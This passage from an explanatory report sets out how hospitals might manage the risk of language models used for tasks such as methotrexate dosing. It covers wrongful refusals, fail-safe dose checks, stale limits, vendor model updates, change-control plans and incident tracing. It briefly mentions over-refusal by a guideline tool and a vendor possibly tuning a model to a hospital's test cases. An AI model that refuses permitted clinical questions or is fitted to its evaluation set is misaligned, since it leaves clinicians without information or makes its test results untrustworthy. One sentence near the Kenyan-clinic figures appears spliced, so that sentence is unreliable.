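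MHRA classes the 35 wrong refusals as omissions, but they are less dangerous than most omissions. A clinician who reads that the tool lacks information knows to look elsewhere, whereas an answer that recommends methotrexate without the warning about trimethoprim looks complete. Workshop participants argued that missing information can be as harmful as invented information, especially when clinicians do not know anything is missing. A regulator that counted only hallucinations would give a perfect score to a tool that refused every question. AutoMedica revised SmartGuideline after the workshop to reduce the refusals.

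Some participants proposed sorting uses into three zones. In "no-go areas", where errors could be severe, a model should never act without human oversight. "Caution zones" include clinical summaries, which need close supervision. "Safe zones" include administrative work and patient engagement, though calling patient engagement safe seems optimistic if it includes chatbots that answer medical questions without a clinician checking the answers.

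### Reducing risk without probabilities

A hospital can restrict where it uses a model without estimating any probabilities. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) recommend strategies that don't need such estimates when nobody can list all the possible accidents or estimate how often they happen. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields.

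A hospital can build a safety margin into its dose limits, much as engineers build lifts to carry more than the expected load. If the limit is well below the dose known to cause harm, a moderate error in the patient's weight matters less. The hospital can also make the rule check fail-safe, so that it blocks a proposal and alerts a pharmacist whenever it cannot read the weight or kidney result needed to check the dose.

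Restricting which drugs the model is used for can prevent more dangerous orders than the weekly limit. In the earlier example, wrong intervals accounted for about 28 of the 30 dangerous orders a year without that limit. If they all involved drugs taken less often than daily, excluding those drugs would leave one or two dangerous orders a year, compared with about four if the hospital added the weekly limit instead. The hospital also would not need to know how often the model gets methotrexate wrong. However, doctors would have to dose the excluded drugs without the model, and they would make some errors.

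There is little evidence for the catalogue as a whole. Gutfraind and Bier cite one project to reduce hallucinations, in which 15% of the strategies seemed highly promising and new to the team, and another 31% were already familiar. These figures don't measure how many hallucinations the strategies prevented. They also warn that overlapping safeguards can introduce new kinds of failure, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the dosing example, a fail-safe check that blocks too many proposals could overload the pharmacist and delay an urgent drug.

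A hospital also cannot use these strategies to determine when it has done enough. Gutfraind and Bier expect engineers to move towards probabilities as they collect more data, so a hospital might start with tight restrictions and relax them only when its measurements justify it.

### How a check goes stale

A dose limit that was correct at launch becomes wrong when the guideline changes, and nothing on the clinician's screen shows this. The formula for the seized valve on the pressure tank therefore applies here too, and the average PFD is roughly the failure rate times half the interval between proof tests.

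Suppose a drug's dose limit goes out of date once every five years on average, a rate of 0.2 a year. A pharmacist tests the limit by comparing it with the current guideline and confirming that the software blocks any dose above the limit.

- Tested yearly: 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1
- Tested monthly: 0.2 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.008

These figures assume the pharmacist corrects the limit immediately. With monthly tests, if a correction takes two weeks, the limit is wrong for about twice as long on average, and the PFD rises to 0.016.

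The PFD is higher if the monthly test is incomplete. If the test misses a fifth of the faults, the missed faults build up at 0.04 a year until somebody reviews the whole system. With a full review every five years, they add 0.04 × 5 / 2 = 0.1 to the PFD. The monthly test is then no better than a complete test once a year. The hospital also has to add the proportion of dangerous answers that the check misses even when its limits are up to date.

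### Why a model update is different

A constant failure rate does not describe a language model whose behavior can change the day its vendor replaces it. A valve can seize in one plant while thousands of others keep working, but a model update can introduce the same error in every hospital using it at once. An update can also improve the model's answers for most drugs while making them worse for methotrexate. Testing reveals such an error but, unlike repairing a valve, does not restore the system to a known condition.

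An update can also make earlier evidence irrelevant. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists "proven in use" among the arguments engineers commonly make for conventional systems. This argument depends on the product staying the same. If the vendor replaces the dosing model every three months, each version makes only 2,500 recommendations at this hospital. Even if clinicians checked them all and found nothing dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous recommendations would be 3/2,500, or 0.12%. Ten years of perfect results would not lower it, because the count restarts with each version. The hospital could reuse some of the earlier evidence only if it could show that the versions behave alike.

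Clinicians' experience with a model also goes out of date when the model changes. A doctor who has learned that the old version made errors for patients with kidney disease may watch for those errors and overlook new ones.

A hospital can reduce the work of retesting by running the old and new versions of the model on the same stored cases. If the drug, amount, unit or interval differs in only 60 of 3,000 cases, clinicians who have already judged the old answers need to assess only those 60 new answers, plus any changes in the warnings. The hospital should not share the cases with the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to them.

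A hospital also needs to be able to return to the previous version of a model if the new one is worse. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), a pharmacist responsible for electronic prescribing at a London hospital trust, calls for version records, audit trails and rollback under the control of clinical teams. Rollback works only if the vendor keeps the old version available, so the hospital should require this in the contract.

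### Agreeing on changes in advance

Since the end of 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers agree on some future changes in advance with the Food and Drug Administration. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as the plan describes without a new application.

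For the dosing model, a plan might allow the manufacturer to add a drug after testing it on 3,000 new cases, but only if dangerous answers did not become more common in any group of patients. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. Setting the criterion in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

The plan requires the manufacturer to know what will change. This works for a revised dose table or a planned round of training, but works poorly when the underlying language model is replaced. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's model may learn only that a new version exists, so it can test the new version's behaviour but cannot describe the change in advance.

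### Incident reports and missing denominators

Hospitals also rely on staff to report errors after release. About half of patient safety events go unreported, according to US government data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). The patient safety organisation ECRI attributes under-reporting to complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff feel unsafe speaking up. The AI Airlock participants said many clinicians may not know that Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices also covers software and AI.

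The number of reports can therefore be misleading. Suppose clinicians place 30 dangerous orders a year, and staff recognise 10 of them and report half of those, giving 5 reports. If a campaign persuades staff to report every error they recognise, the count doubles to 10 although the model is no worse. If an update doubles the dangerous orders, so that staff recognise 20, but tired staff report only a quarter of those, the count stays at 5.

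*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes tracing each problem from its origin to the patient, with something to monitor at every step. The table applies the paper's five steps to the methotrexate case.

| Step | What happens | What the hospital could count |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness before the model runs | The record contains a daily interval | Records with missing or conflicting intervals |
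| Model output | The model proposes 10 mg daily | Dangerous answers per 1,000, for each model version |
| Human response | The clinician accepts the proposal | Share of wrong proposals that clinicians accept |
| Effect on care | The patient receives seven times the weekly dose | Wrong orders, delays and extra tests |
| Harm | The patient's bone marrow fails | Injuries and near misses per 1,000 recommendations |

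The hospital sets a threshold for each count in advance and decides what to do if the count exceeds it, such as restricting the model to fewer drugs or returning to the previous version. Incident reports would include the software version, the output, what the user did with it and, where possible, the number of patients exposed, which is needed to calculate an injury rate.

The Kenyan clinics described earlier show the value of following an error beyond the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in those clinics appeared in the final documentation. If clinicians accepted all 67, they let through 58% of the harmful recommendations (95% interval about 49% to 67%), nearly three times the 20% in the original dosing example. Some clinicians may have recorded a recommendation without acting on it. In 118 encounters, which may overlap with those above, existing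 risks were fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin have not tested their scheme prospectively, and they set no universal thresholds. They did not search systematically for the studies they cite, so their evidence supports the individual steps better than the scheme as a whole.

A single hospital may also have too few cases to notice a problem. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose estimating the probability of an adverse outcome of a given severity for one workflow and one model version, adjusted for how ill the patients are. They acknowledge that this figure does not show how much harm the AI caused without a valid comparison group. They also want to monitor failures that affect many institutions through a shared vendor or model. If an update caused one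 extra injury a year at each of 100 hospitals, each hospital might dismiss its own case as chance, but a shared register that recorded model versions could reveal all 100 injuries.
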